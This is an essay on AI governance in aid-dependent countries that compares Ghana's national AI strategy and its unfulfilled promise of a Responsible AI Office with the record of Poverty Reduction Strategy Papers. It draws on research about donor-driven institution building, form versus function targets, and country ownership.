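# Foreign aid and AI oversight: what Poverty Reduction Strategy Papers teach about building lasting regulators

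## What were Poverty Reduction Strategy Papers, and why compare AI strategies with them?

A national AI strategy is a government's plan for developing, using and regulating artificial intelligence. Many low- and middle-income countries write theirs with help from foreign aid agencies, United Nations bodies, non-profit groups and companies, and in some of these plans the government promises a new public office to oversee the technology. Aid agencies have worked in a similar way before. From 1999 the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) required poor countries to write national plans called Poverty Reduction Strategy Papers (PRSPs) to qualify for debt relief and cheap loans, and evaluators recorded what followed. That record bears on when outside help leaves a country with a working AI regulator rather than only a document.

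### An office promised twice

Ghana's AI strategy shows the difficulty. In 2022 the country's communications ministry drew up the ten-year strategy, for 2023 to 2033, with three outside partners: FAIR Forward, a project of the German aid agency GIZ; Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments; and The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit. Together they interviewed about 40 experts and held four workshops for officials. At the third, on 11 August 2022, officials reviewed the draft recommendations, according to The Future Society's *Cross-ministerial consultation workshop for Ghana’s National AI Strategy* (2022).

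The finished text of Ghana's AI strategy, archived as *Ghana National AI Strategy* (2023) in AGORA, a collection of AI policy documents, ends by recommending a Responsible AI Office "within the first year". The office was to be independent and well resourced, modelled on offices in Singapore, Egypt and the United Kingdom. AGORA dates the strategy to October 2023, while *State of Internet Freedom in Africa 2025* (2025), a report by the African digital-policy organisation CIPESA, dates it to 22 October 2022. Counting from either date, the first year was over by October 2024.

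On 24 April 2026 Ghana's next president, John Dramani Mahama, launched a successor strategy for 2025 to 2035. The title page of the Ministry of Communication's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) repeats the earlier mission statement word for word, and the eight headings that iAfrica listed for the new plan match the eight in the old one. Class FM's *Mahama launches National AI Strategy to drive Ghana's digital transformation* reported that the government "will establish" the office, which the earlier strategy had also promised. Before a summit five months after the launch, a MyJoyOnline commentary still listed the office's mandate among the things the minister could usefully explain there.

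Two days before the launch, Ghana's national contact point added the older strategy to a policy database run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. In the OECD's *Republic of Ghana National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2023–2033* (2026), the answer to whether a mechanism exists to monitor implementation is "Yes", and that mechanism is the Responsible AI Office.

### Donors, advice and conditions

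Here, a donor is a government, international body, foundation or company that pays for or staffs assistance to another country's government. GIZ, the World Bank and UNESCO (the UN's education, science and culture agency) are all donors. Donors give grants, make concessional loans (at interest rates well below the market's), and provide technical assistance, meaning advice, training or staff instead of money. The help with Ghana's first strategy was largely technical assistance. UNESCO also worked with the ministry on a readiness assessment, a structured survey of a country's laws, skills and infrastructure for AI. Officials discussed its findings on 31 March 2026, at the event where the minister announced the launch date (Ghana Chamber of Telecommunications, *Ghana to Launch National AI Strategy on April 24*, 2026).

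Conditionality means making money or debt relief depend on the recipient doing something specified, such as reducing its deficit, passing a law or writing a plan. PRSPs were plans required in this way. Advice alone gives a donor no such leverage, though the same donor can both give advice and attach conditions to a loan.

### What there is to oversee when the AI comes from abroad

A government that buys its AI from foreign companies has little say over how those companies train their models. It has more control over how AI is used at home. It can decide what officials may type into a system and which tools a hospital or tax office may buy, check whether a tool works for the people it will assess, and set out who is responsible when it fails. Ghana's first strategy warned that models built on foreign data can produce biased results in Ghana.

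At a forum on 21 October 2026, the communications minister, Samuel Nartey George, raised a more immediate problem. He said that analysts in ministers' offices were entering classified government material into ChatGPT and Claude, according to Ghanamma's *Sam George outlines $270m AI investment in Ghana* (2026). He called this a critical national risk and questioned what the country's data residency law was worth if government institutions did this.

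Of the $270 million he outlined as a remedy, $250 million would go to infrastructure and computing capacity, $20 million to an AI investment fund, and none to oversight. According to Ghanamma's *Phase I of Ghana’s AI data centre to be completed in 2 years* (2026), the first phase of a national data centre is due within two years and should reduce reliance on foreign providers. But a data centre in Accra would not stop an analyst from pasting a memo into a foreign chatbot. Somebody would have to set a rule against it, check whether ministries follow the rule, and have the power to enforce it.

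That is the work of an oversight body: a public institution with the power to examine how a technology is used and to require changes. A data protection authority is the commonest example. An oversight body is a working one if it passes four tests:

1. It has a legal mandate. A law or regulation, and not only a strategy or a speech, gives it the power to examine and to require changes.
2. It has a domestic budget line, so that the country's own treasury pays for it.
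3. It has its own staff, people it employs itself, as opposed to consultants or advisers on a donor's payroll.
4. It has a record of decisions, such as orders, refusals, penalties or published findings about particular systems.

The body is durable if it still passes all four tests after the outside funding ends. The following sections apply these tests to oversight bodies for AI and other technologies. The tests are deliberately basic. A body that fails them can hardly make decisions, though passing them does not ensure that its decisions are good.

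In the executive summary of Ghana's first strategy, the proposed office's tasks are to coordinate institutions, champion responsible AI and monitor the strategy's progress. The summary gives it no power to inspect a system or order a change. An office set up this way would be a coordinator rather than an oversight body, even if it opened on time with a full staff. Ghana's existing Data Protection Commission is closer to the definition, and the Ministry of Communication's *Ghana launches national AI strategy to drive digital transformation and economic growth* (2026) names it among the agencies that will support implementation.

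### Where the strategy papers came from

The PRSP began as an attempt to fix the problems of earlier aid. *The Poverty Reduction Strategy Initiative* (2004), by the World Bank's own evaluation department, traces it to disappointment with the 1990s, when the share of people in Sub-Saharan Africa living on less than a dollar a day rose from 47 percent in 1990 to 49 percent in 2000.

Lenders were also unhappy with the Policy Framework Papers behind their loans. In theory, these papers set out each government's own programme. But in a 1998 external review, which the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office later quoted, ministers and senior officials complained that the Fund brought "uniform drafts (with spaces to be filled in)" from Washington and that one country's paper had become hard to tell from another's.

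In 1996 the two lenders launched the Heavily Indebted Poor Countries Initiative (HIPC) to reduce the poorest borrowers' debts to a level they could manage. A network of campaigning groups then pressed for the savings to reach poor people, and in 1999 the lenders changed the rules. The 38 countries that qualified for HIPC had to prepare and carry out a PRSP to get debt relief, and more than 80 low-income countries had to complete one to keep receiving concessional loans.

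### The procedure, step by step

Tanzania went through the procedure early, and its dates give an idea of the pace.

The first step was an interim paper. *Poverty Reduction Strategy Papers* (2000), a progress report by IMF and World Bank staff, lists its minimum contents: a commitment to reducing poverty, a summary of what the government knew about poverty, a description of its existing strategy, a three-year macroeconomic framework with a table of policies, and a plan for producing the full paper with public participation. The interim paper required no consultation. It was introduced because consultation takes time and indebted countries were waiting for money. With an interim paper in place, a country could reach the HIPC decision point, where the two lenders' boards find it eligible, creditors commit to reducing its debt, and some relief can start at once. Tanzania's interim paper went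 to the IMF's board on 31 March 2000 and to the World Bank's on 4 April.

The full paper came next. The IMF and World Bank's *Poverty Reduction Strategy Papers* (1999), the founding document, left the drafting to the government, which could draw on outside expertise as needed. The government was to diagnose poverty, consult widely, set long-term goals, and break them into yearly or half-yearly targets. For example, a literacy goal might become a yearly target for primary school enrolment.

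How much else the lenders should prescribe was disputed from the start. When the IMF's board discussed the scheme in December 1999, some directors wanted a minimum set of core elements, but the board as a whole agreed that there could be no rigid blueprint, according to the chairman's concluding remarks (IMF (1999)). Governments later asked for clearer guidance, and the staffs listed four things they expected to find: an account of the participation, a diagnosis of poverty, targets with a system for monitoring them, and a list of priority actions. Directors also worried about what the papers would cost poor governments to produce and asked for more donor support and technical assistance, so outside help with the writing was part of the design from the first month.

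Tanzania's full paper reached the World Bank's board on 30 November 2000, eight months after the interim one. The Bank's evaluators later put the average gap across countries at 20 months.

Staff of the two institutions then wrote a joint staff assessment, in which they recommended whether the boards should endorse the strategy as a basis for concessional lending. They described the government's consultations but made no recommendation on whether to accept them. Before the assessment, a joint mission visited the country and told the government what it had to change to win a favourable recommendation. The founding document assumed that governments would normally wait for one before going to the boards. Because most of the bargaining came before the strategy reached the boards, an outright rejection was unlikely. Joint Staff Advisory Notes replaced these assessments after the IMF changed its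 rules in November 2004.

A country's access to loans depended on approval by the two boards, each of which looked mainly at the policies in its own area. Without an endorsed paper or progress report from the previous twelve months, a country could not normally get a new loan from the IMF's facility for poor countries and would struggle to get the World Bank's higher levels of lending.

Starting a year later, the government had to submit an annual progress report explaining which targets it had met and why it had missed others. Staff commented on each report, and it went to both boards. Tanzania's first report reached the Bank's board on 27 November 2001. The founding document also suggested a complete update of the strategy every three years.

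For indebted countries, the last step was the completion point, where debt relief became irrevocable. According to the IMF's *Debt Relief Under the Heavily Indebted Poor Countries Initiative* (2023), a country had to adopt its PRSP and implement it for at least one year, keep a good record under its IMF and World Bank programmes, and carry out the key reforms agreed at the decision point. By February 2023, 36 of 39 eligible or potentially eligible countries had reached the completion point, including Tanzania, and Somalia followed that December. Somalia's external public debt fell from $5.3 billion (64 percent of its yearly output) at the end of 2018 to $0.6 billion (less than 6 percent) at the end of 2023, according to the IMF's *Key Questions on Somalia*.

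Most of these steps ended when people in Washington accepted a document. The year of implementation required more than that, but the main evidence for it was another document, the government's own progress report.

### Five principles

The founding document set five principles for the papers. A strategy should be country-driven, with broad participation by civil society in adopting and monitoring it. It should be results-oriented, with goals for improving poor people's lives and indicators to track progress. It should be comprehensive, because poverty has several dimensions and lasting reduction also needs growth and a stable economy. It should rest on partnership, so that donors coordinate around the government's plan. It should take a long-term perspective, because institutions change slowly.

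The drafters called the first principle, country ownership, "paramount". It meant that a country's own leaders and institutions should want the policy, shape it, and be willing to carry it out without outside pressure. By September 2000 the two staffs were acknowledging a tension between ownership and the boards' right to decide whether a paper was good enough to lend against. They hoped that steady dialogue would ease the tension, but four years later the Bank's evaluators thought it was inherent in the design.

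### Why set the two side by side

The similarity is easiest to see in Ghana, which has written both a poverty strategy and an AI strategy. The 1999 document that launched PRSPs named Ghana and Uganda as countries already well advanced on their own poverty strategies, and Ghana's interim PRSP went to the World Bank and IMF boards in August 2000. Two decades later, Ghana's government was again writing a long-term national plan, this time for AI, with foreign partners, consultation workshops and a list of institutions to be created. Other countries have written AI strategies in much the same way. Rwanda's AI policy had help from two of the same organizations, GIZ and The Future Society, and University College Dublin wrote in April 2025 that both countries had set up or planned to set up Responsible AI offices.

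PRSPs are a useful comparison because there has been time to study their results. Dozens of countries wrote them under one set of rules, and evaluators from the lenders and from outside later examined what had changed in ministries and budgets. The AI strategies are too new for that kind of evaluation. Ghana's ministry, for example, promised a delivery framework with yearly milestones only in July 2026, "to answer implementation doubts" in the words of B&FT's *Nat’l AI Delivery Framework in the offing* (2026).

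PRSPs also differ from AI strategies. Some PRSPs were tied to debt relief worth billions, while the partners in Ghana's AI strategies appear mainly as advisers and supporters, and their incentives need to be examined separately. A PRSP was also a plan for spending and economic policy, and did not have to create a regulator. The biosafety, medicines and data protection agencies that donors have helped to build are closer precedents for creating one.

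## Why do governments and donors settle for documents?

The World Bank's own evaluators found in 2004 that governments writing PRSPs had concentrated on finishing the documents that brought them money. Much the same thing has happened in aid for courts, budgets and environmental agencies, which suggests that careless or cynical officials are not the main cause. Researchers who study those fields think that settling for a document, or for an office that exists mainly on an organisation chart, is often sensible for everyone involved.

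### Copying the look of a working state

The best-known explanation comes from Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012), who asked in *Looking Like a State* how governments and donors can spend decades on reform and gain so little ability to carry anything out. Their main answer is isomorphic mimicry, which means copying the outward shape of successful institutions without gaining their ability to perform. Sociologists had borrowed the term from biology, where an edible butterfly can escape predators by looking like a foul-tasting one.

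After violent unrest in the Solomon Islands in the early 2000s, an international mission built a modern courthouse and jail there for millions of dollars. In the first year, officials used the courthouse twice and the jail held a handful of inmates. Meanwhile, a backlog of 800 cases kept growing, magistrates seldom visited, and court officials got paid only when there was money.

Pritchett and his co-authors explain such cases by how an organisation can justify its budget and powers. It can do its job well enough for people to notice, or its leaders can point out that its law and structure match what experts call best practice abroad. If funders and ministers can tell good work from bad and reward the good, managers have a reason to find out what works locally. But if funders mainly reward conformity with an approved design, copying the design is safer. Front-line staff then learn to follow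 the rules, or to seem to, and some managers use the organisation to enrich themselves.

Once the copy exists, donors and governments tend to ask it to do everything the original does. The new organisation cannot, and its failure discredits the reform with the people whose support it needed. The three scholars call this premature load bearing.

When a policy fails, officials and donors respond in ways that each look reasonable. Officials adopt a better policy, which is just as hard to carry out as the old one. Donors pay for training, though lack of training may not have been the problem. They set up a special project unit outside the normal bureaucracy, and it does well on a budget that the rest of government will never have. Or they put more money into the same design because it works in countries such as Denmark. Each response takes years and produces activity to report, so a state can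 look for decades as if it is reforming.

India's schools show that visible improvements may do little to change how staff behave. In 1996 researchers found that 48 percent of teachers were absent in the rural areas they surveyed. A national programme launched in 2001 paid for more teachers, more training and better buildings, and enrolment rose. When the researchers went back in 2008, their preliminary figure for teacher absence was again 48 percent.

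Pritchett and colleagues used indices of government performance to show how slow progress has been more generally. On a scale where Somalia scores 1 and Singapore 10, Myanmar scored 2.5 in 2008, sixty years after independence. Even if it had started at 1, it had gained only 0.025 points a year, and at that pace it would take another 300 years to reach Singapore's score. For the 15 weakest countries, the average across three indices was 672 years. These numbers are poor forecasts, because the scores rest on subjective judgements and the calculation assumes steady progress, while some states, including Singapore, improved quickly. Still, they make it hard to believe that capability has been growing unnoticed behind the new laws and offices.

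Governments can sensibly copy some things. A vaccine works much the same way everywhere, and a government would be foolish to invent its own. Copying is a problem in work where many officials must judge case by case, such as teaching or settling disputes. AI oversight looks like this kind of work. A ministry can adapt a foreign AI law in a few weeks, but someone still has to judge whether a particular diagnostic tool suits a particular hospital's patients.

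### Laws that outran practice

Andrews looked for the same pattern in public financial management, the systems by which governments plan, spend and account for money. Donors had supported reforms in this area across Africa for years. They had also agreed on a scorecard, PEFA, which grades a government from A to D on 73 points. *How Far Have Public Financial Management Reforms Come in Africa?* (Andrews, 2010) used the grades of 31 African governments. The assessments date from before mid-2008, according to *A Stock-Take on African PFM* (Andrews, 2010).

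Some of the 73 points are mostly about rules. A government can get a C on budget preparation for having a rudimentary budget calendar, even if officials run well behind it. Other points require officials to act. A government can get a C on long-term planning only if its officials produce forecasts for at least two years ahead and renew them every year. Five governments got a D on the calendar, and ten got a D on the forecasts.

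Three people, working blind and independently, sorted 64 of the points into 26 about laws and procedures and 38 about practice, and seldom disagreed. With an A worth 4 and a D worth 1, the 31 governments averaged 2.33 on laws and procedures and 1.91 on practice. Between six and seven governments got a D on a typical point about laws and procedures, compared with 13 or 14 on a typical point about practice.

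Mozambique's reforms look impressive from outside. Its financial system scored better than those of all other African countries except South Africa and Mauritius. Yet the country averaged a B for its laws and systems and a C for how officials used them. Officials in the spending ministries told researchers that the new system required management skills they did not have, and that nobody had asked them what they needed.

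Scores were also higher where fewer people had to change their habits. The average was 2.42 where a small central group such as the treasury could do the work, compared with 1.97 where the work was spread across ministries. Seven governments got a D for reconciling their bank accounts, which a treasury can largely do alone, but 19 got one for clearing advances and suspense accounts, which many ministries hold. Andrews (2014), in *Why distributed end users often limit public financial management reform success*, made the same point about budgeters and accountants in sector ministries, who often do not fully use the laws and systems that reformers introduce.

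AI oversight has this problem too. Ghana's communications minister was worried about analysts using chatbots. Those analysts work in many ministers' offices, and a rule from a central AI office would have to change each analyst's habits.

Andrews (2009), in *Isomorphism and the Limits to African Public Financial Management Reform*, argued that reform stops at the rules because governments sought legitimacy more than efficiency, so they changed what outsiders could see and what a few professionals at the centre could deliver.

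The scorecard is a snapshot, though, so it cannot show whether practice was catching up, and it does not prove that donors caused the gap. De Renzio, Andrews and Mills (2010), in *Evaluation of Donor Support to Public Financial Management (PFM) Reform*, compared 100 countries and found that those with more donor help had slightly better systems. An extra $40–50 million a year was associated with a score half a grade point higher, roughly a C+ instead of a C. The link was stronger for rules than for practice. But donors may have given more to governments that were already reforming, and the researchers could not establish which came first.

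### Form targets and function targets

Aid agencies usually have to say in advance how they will judge whether a project has succeeded. A form target is met when an institution or document exists, and a function target is met when it does its job. In *Aiming at the Wrong Targets*, Buch, Buntaine and Parks (2015) collected hundreds of such targets to find out which governments get which kind. The effect sizes below come from this working paper, and the journal version appeared in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2017.

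They chose World Bank projects on the environment and natural resources because these focus almost entirely on building institutions and because donors tend to care more about the subject than recipient governments do. Their first dataset covers 250 projects that ended between 2003 and 2009 and spent more than a tenth of their money on strengthening environmental institutions. They extracted 826 targets from the project evaluations, and three assistants coded each one. All three agreed on 72 percent of the targets, and one author settled the rest.

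Of the 826 targets, 285 measured form, such as whether Ghana's Environmental Protection Agency had an office in each of the country's ten regions. Another 380 measured function, such as the share of water that Senegal's water company lost or could not account for. The remaining 161 measured action, such as whether an agency had updated Argentina's forest inventory, without any check on the results. The researchers grouped action targets with form targets, and the findings held when they dropped the action targets instead.

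By this coding, Ghana's promise of a Responsible AI Office within a year was a form target. Inspecting ten AI systems would be an action target, and a target such as fewer wrongful benefit refusals by automated systems would be a function target. A record of decisions, the last of the four tests for a working oversight body, is therefore evidence of action. It shows that the body is doing something, but doesn't prove that the results are good.

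The researchers measured dependence on aid in four ways: the share of a project's World Bank funding that was concessional (offered on below-market terms), the concessional share of the country's whole World Bank portfolio, income per person, and the Bank's own income categories. By all four measures, governments that depended more on aid were less likely to have function targets.

The first measure is the concessional share of a project's money. In a model that allows for differences between countries, its coefficient is −0.78 in log-odds, with a standard error of 0.32. Going from no concessional money to all concessional money therefore multiplies the odds of a function target by e^−0.78, or about 0.46. A 50 percent chance of a function target would fall to about 31 percent. The researchers' own simulations also gave a drop of about 20 points. Moving from the low-income to the lower-middle-income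 group, or from the 10th to the 90th percentile of income, raised the chance by about as much.

This result is less certain because the researchers used one-sided tests, which are easier to pass than two-sided tests. A two-sided test would double the reported probability for the portfolio measure from 0.04 to 0.08, above the usual 5 percent threshold. Dependence on aid was also not the strongest predictor. Projects that the Bank's environment board reviewed were much less likely to have function targets, whatever the country's income. The researchers had expected this because they thought borrowers care less about purely environmental projects and do more of them for show.

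They then tested the models, unchanged, on a second dataset they had not used to build them. It has 454 targets from 79 projects that the Bank approved between 2009 and 2011. They measured how often each model ranked a randomly chosen function target above a randomly chosen target of another kind. All four models did better than guessing, which would be right half the time. Aid dependence was the second most useful predictor in each model, after the environment board.

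Aid dependence passed this test, but natural resource income did not. In the first dataset, governments with more income from oil, minerals and other natural resources had seemed to prefer function targets. In the new data, including that income mostly made the predictions worse, and the researchers concluded that the earlier finding was probably an accident of the sample.

### Why the easy target wins

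Buch and colleagues explain the pattern by comparing the effort a government puts into each kind of target with what it gets in return. Suppose that a form target takes 2 units of effort and a function target takes 8. All numbers in this example are invented.

Country A depends on aid. Its donors reward it for meeting either kind of target, so form brings a payoff of 10 and function brings 12. The extra 2 comes from citizens who notice better services. Country B can borrow elsewhere and gains almost nothing from pleasing donors, so its payoff is only 1 for form but still 12 for function.

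| | Form target | Function target | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 10 − 2 = 8 | 12 − 8 = 4 | Form |
| Country B | 1 − 2 = −1 | 12 − 8 = 4 | Function |
| Country A, if donors cut the reward for form to 1 | 1 − 2 = −1 | 12 − 8 = 4 | Function |

A function target costs 6 more than a form target, so a government will choose it only if it brings more than 6 in extra reward. Country A would get 2 extra, so it chooses form, while Country B would get 11 and chooses function. Country A's leaders may care about clean water just as much as Country B's do, but A's donors reward form nearly as much as function. If they cut the reward for form below 6, A's government would switch.

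The example assumes that a government always meets the target it picks. Suppose instead that Country A has an even chance of meeting the function target and gets nothing if it fails. The expected reward falls from 12 to 6, and after the cost of 8 the government expects to lose 2. If donors have also cut the reward for form to 1, it expects to lose either way and does best to turn the project down. For the weakest governments, it may not be enough for donors to stop rewarding form.

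Function targets do seem to be harder to meet, and especially to sustain. Governments met 70 percent of the function targets for which the evaluations gave a starting point, against 76 percent of the form targets. The gap was much wider when the researchers searched government websites, news archives and non-profit reports in early 2013 to see what had lasted. They found that 97 percent of the form targets still held, against 59 percent of the function targets. They could trace only 42 percent of all the targets, and the rest may have fared worse. Comparing form and function targets within the same project, which removes differences between countries, they estimated that choosing form raises the chance of a lasting result from 59 to 96 percent.

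So an agency's survival some years after the donor leaves is weak evidence that it works, since nearly all the form targets that the researchers could trace had lasted. An AI office could easily still exist after its funding ends without ever having stopped a bad system.

From a finance ministry's point of view, picking the form target is reasonable. Philipp Krause, of the London think tank ODI, defended such choices in *Of institutions and butterflies* (2013), arguing that a government will adopt an institution it does not much want if doing so brings debt relief and cheap loans, because the alternative is to raise taxes. The PRSP was one of Krause's examples. One planning model was very unlikely to suit every country borrowing from the World Bank's fund for the poorest, and the papers often did not fit the way governments really made decisions. Krause called this mismatch a perfect example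 of a "ceremonial institution".

### Why donor staff go along with it

A donor could refuse easy targets, but World Bank staff negotiate each project's targets with officials from the borrowing country, and Bank officials told Buch and colleagues that formal rules hardly limit which targets they choose.

Bank staff have their own reasons to prefer form. Earlier research suggests that the Bank rewards them, in pay, promotion and standing, mainly for getting projects approved and money lent. Each project must pass internal review, where monitoring specialists look for targets it can feasibly meet. For weak governments, those targets are usually about form. Meeting them also helps the country later, because the Bank's formula for allocating its cheapest money takes past project performance into account.

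The same three researchers wrote on the political science site Good Authority that cosmetic reforms let everyone involved, from project managers and contractors to the recipient government, "declare victory". They also quoted Andrew Natsios, who ran the US aid agency USAID from 2001 to 2006 and complained that the programmes that are easiest to measure bring about the least change.

The evidence for this part of the argument is weaker than for the rest. Buch and colleagues know which targets each project ended up with, but not who proposed them. The totals would look the same if Bank staff wrote most of the form targets and officials merely agreed. In that case, anyone who wants a different outcome would need to change the rewards inside the Bank.

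### Does the form have to come first?

A more innocent explanation is that poor countries may choose form targets because they still lack the forms. A government with no pollution laboratory can hardly enforce pollution limits, so its first project might reasonably aim to set one up.

To test this, Buch and colleagues added to their models whether a country had a national environment ministry and whether that ministry was new (up to five years old) or established. If missing institutions were the real reason for choosing form, the effect of aid dependence should have shrunk, but it stayed about the same. The ministry's age had no detectable effect on the choice of targets. Using the date of a country's main environmental law instead of the ministry made no difference. According to Brookings' *Why developing countries get stuck with weak institutions*, a short account of the journal version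 by Parks, the finding also held after the researchers allowed for income per person.

This rules out the simplest version of the objection, that countries choose form because they have no ministry or law at all. A subtler version is still possible, because the check records only when a government created a ministry and passed a law, not whether the ministry had staff, a budget or any influence. The argument about mimicry implies that many of these ministries existed mostly on paper. A country could have had a ministry for fifteen years and still have needed regional offices, inspectors and laboratories before it could aim at cleaner air.

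Dependence on aid is also hard to separate from weakness of the state. Countries qualify for the cheapest loans because they are poor and uncreditworthy, and poor states tend to have weaker administrations. Their officials may choose form because donors reward it, or because they doubt that they could deliver anything else, like Country A with its even chance of success. The researchers expected Bank staff to push form targets on low-capacity governments, which implies that capacity matters as well as money.

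Andrews's scorecard, which sorts the 31 African governments into five groups by performance, offers some support for the idea that forms come first. The middle group had improved its laws and central agencies while practice remained weak. The top group had good laws and seemed to be improving its practice. These could be two stages of the same process, but the groups contain different countries at a single moment, and Andrews warned against concluding that the others just needed time. Laws go unused because nobody gave officials the authority or the incentive to apply them, and waiting does not change that. Pritchett and his co-authors found that the median country made no progress on bureaucratic quality between 1985 and 2009. Settling the question would require following the same agencies for years to see how many start to work.

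Some copied institutions have worked. Krause points out that in the late nineteenth century Japan took its postal system from Britain, its police from France and its army from Prussia, and adapted them with great success. In the 1990s Swedish officials reformed their budget partly because a European index had placed them in what they called the "spaghetti league" with Italy. In both countries the government chose the model for its own reasons, and its own officials spent a long time adapting it to local conditions.

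Krause contrasts this with what he calls institutional ventriloquism, which happens where a government is too fragmented to act as one. Foreign advisers propose, plan and carry out the reform, and each government unit aligns itself with whichever donor offers money and staff. The payoff example does not apply to such a country, because no single government is weighing 8 against 4. ODI and the World Bank studied eight countries recovering from conflict. Seven had tried to introduce multi-year budget plans, often while their officials were still struggling to make the annual budget credible, and one succeeded.

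## Does country ownership explain which plans were carried out?

Japan and Sweden made copied institutions work because their own governments wanted them. Many economists also concluded from the aid programmes of the 1980s and 1990s that reform lasts only where a country's own leaders want it, which is the argument for country ownership. If it is right, domestic politics should explain which reforms succeeded, and extra effort by donors should make little difference.

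### Adjustment loans before the PRSPs

In the 1980s the World Bank began lending to governments in return for policy reforms, such as opening up trade or selling state companies. In *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes?* (2000), Dollar and Svensson, both economists at the Bank, collected records of 272 of these structural adjustment loans, all of which ended between 1980 and 1995.

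The study used ratings of each programme's success from the Bank's evaluation department. The department's staff visited after the loan ended and judged whether the reform had happened, for example whether trade had become freer. A government could meet minor loan conditions and still fail. By this standard, 36 percent of the programmes failed. The ratings were subjective but fitted the economic record fairly well. Between the start of a programme and three years after its end, inflation fell by almost 33 percentage points more where programmes succeeded than where they failed.

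Dollar and Svensson tried to explain the ratings with four political factors: whether voters had elected the government, how long its leader had held power, how many government crises broke out during the programme, and how ethnically divided the country was. Elected governments ran 50 percent of the successful programmes and 32 percent of the failed ones. With other factors at their average, a newly elected government had a 95 percent chance of success. An authoritarian leader who had already ruled for 13 years had about a 65 percent chance.

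Using these four facts alone, the economists classified 75 percent of 220 programmes correctly. Guessing "success" every time would have been right about 64 percent of the time, so the political facts improved the predictions, but by less than the 75 percent figure suggests. The economists also counted government crises while each programme was running, so that fact was not available in advance, and a painful reform can itself cause a crisis.

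The donor's side of the records looked much the same for successes and failures, except for supervision. Successful loans carried 45 conditions on average and failed loans 44, and the average loan was $160 million in one group and $153 million in the other. But Bank staff spent an average of 101 weeks supervising a failed programme and 69 weeks supervising a successful one.

Supervision probably did not cause the failures, since staff put more time into loans that were already in trouble. To allow for this, Dollar and Svensson looked for factors that affect staff time but do not otherwise affect success, such as the country's region and population, and used them to predict how much time each loan would normally receive. They found no relationship between predicted time and success, for either supervision or loan preparation.

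The economists found no sign that extra effort helped rescue bad loans, but their corrected estimate is too imprecise to support their conclusion that such effort is fruitless. Before the correction, the coefficient on preparation was 0.97, with a standard error of about 0.4. Afterwards it was 0.09, with a standard error of about 1.1, so the estimate is compatible with both no effect and an effect as large as the uncorrected one.

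Every programme in the sample had a World Bank loan, a problem that no correction could solve. To learn whether the loans themselves made reform more likely, the economists would have needed to compare these programmes with similar reforms that had no outside money, and they pointed out that virtually every modern reform programme had some. The economist Jeffrey Sachs had argued that aid helps committed reformers keep political support by increasing the benefits of reform. The data cannot show whether he was right, only which governments were more likely to succeed among those that had already accepted a loan.

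The study also did not directly measure what leaders wanted. It found that elected governments did better, and ownership is one possible explanation. Still, Dollar and Svensson concluded from the results that donors should look for reformers instead of trying to create them. Their example was Zambia, where the Bank approved four adjustment loans worth $212 million in the 1980s. The government, unelected and long in power, received more than 98 percent of the money, and evaluators rated three of the four programmes as failures.

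### What PRSP countries had before the paper

PRSPs allow a different comparison because many countries followed the same procedure from different starting points. In ten case studies published by the World Bank in 2005, evaluators from the Bank and the IMF concluded that the scheme had added most where governments already led their own planning and managed their donors well, and had changed less where the administration was weak or donors dominated.

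Uganda, which was not among the ten, had the clearest head start. Its government wrote a Poverty Eradication Action Plan in 1997, two years before PRSPs existed, and in 1998 set up a fund within its budget to direct the savings from debt relief to programmes for the poor. In 2000 the two lenders accepted a summary of the revised plan as Uganda's PRSP, so the PRSP was for most purposes the government's own plan under another name. The government revised the plan again in 2004 and replaced it with a broader National Development Plan in 2010, after 13 years.

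Tanzania's government had its own poverty strategy by 1998. It had also begun to repair its relations with donors, after a 1995 report by an independent group under the Canadian economist Gerald Helleiner described how badly those relations had broken down. Its first PRSP was rushed and had evident defects, but the evaluators judged that the process had become established in domestic institutions and had made up for those defects. The government wrote successor strategies in 2005 and 2010, so the cycle of planning and review continued after the first paper.

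Vietnam already had a ten-year strategy and a five-year plan, which the ruling party approved in 2001, when the government wrote its PRSP in 2002. The evaluators described the next task as merging the two sets of plans. Officials brought the PRSP's methods into the five-year plan for 2006 to 2010 and let the separate PRSP lapse.

Guinea went through the same steps with far less effect. Its government consulted the public, planned how to publicise the paper and produced what the evaluators called a "good document". But they found the process inadequate and the implementation limited, and they headed their conclusion "form over substance". By the end of 2003, 1.4 years after the paper, the government had not produced an annual progress report. Guinea had qualified for interim debt relief in December 2000 but did not reach the completion point until September 2012.

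Nicaragua's strategy lost government support after a change of president, but the reporting and debt relief continued. President Arnoldo Alemán's government finished the PRSP in 2001, and Enrique Bolaños took office the following January. Although Bolaños came from the same party and had been Alemán's vice-president, his government thought the strategy gave too little attention to growth and drafted a National Development Plan to replace it. Meanwhile, officials kept sending in the annual reports, and the country reached its completion point for debt relief in January 2004.

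The evaluators' records for six of their ten countries help to test other explanations.

| Country | Human development rank, 2002 | Eligible for HIPC debt relief | Years since the paper, end of 2003 | Annual reports by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albania | 92 | No | 1.6 | 1 |
| Vietnam | 109 | No | 1.6 | 1 |
| Nicaragua | 118 | Yes | 2.3 | 2 |
| Cambodia | 130 | No | 0.9 | 0 |
| Tanzania | 151 | Yes | 3.1 | 2 |
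| Guinea | 159 | Yes | 1.4 | 0 |

A lower rank means a better-off country. Nicaragua was much better off than Tanzania but kept less of its strategy, so national wealth does not explain the difference. The reports do not explain it either, because Nicaragua's officials filed two of them while their colleagues were writing a replacement for the strategy that the reports described.

An earlier plan is not always a sign of ownership. Cambodia had a five-year development plan, which the Asian Development Bank supported. The World Bank and the IMF pressed for a PRSP just as the government was starting a new planning cycle, and the country ended up with two documents. According to the World Bank and IMF's *Summaries of Ten Country Case Studies* (2004), only a small group of officials really owned the PRSP. The planning ministry led the work, senior officials elsewhere were barely involved, and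 the finance ministry played little part until the last stages. Drafts circulated only in English. Several ministries sent in lists of projects for donors to pay for.

Albania had less to build on, because a financial collapse in 1997 had left its government without a strategy or much public trust. But its officials changed what the lenders had offered. They worried that a plan about poverty alone might slow the country's progress towards joining the European Union, so they insisted on giving growth equal weight and renamed the strategy to show it. They also set up monitoring units in most ministries and paid for a central one. The evaluators thought the plan had improved the government's planning, although it had few clear priorities and little support outside the capital. Albania's experience suggests that ownership can grow while a plan is being written, if officials are free to change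 it.

Ownership could explain these cases, but so could administrative capacity. Governments that led their own planning usually had stronger civil services too, and the evaluators listed capacity among the main reasons for success. The evaluators also assessed ownership and progress in the same interviews in 2003, so the progress they saw may have influenced how they judged ownership. Nicaragua is the best evidence that ownership matters apart from capacity, since its civil service changed little in January 2002 and the strategy still lost its backing.

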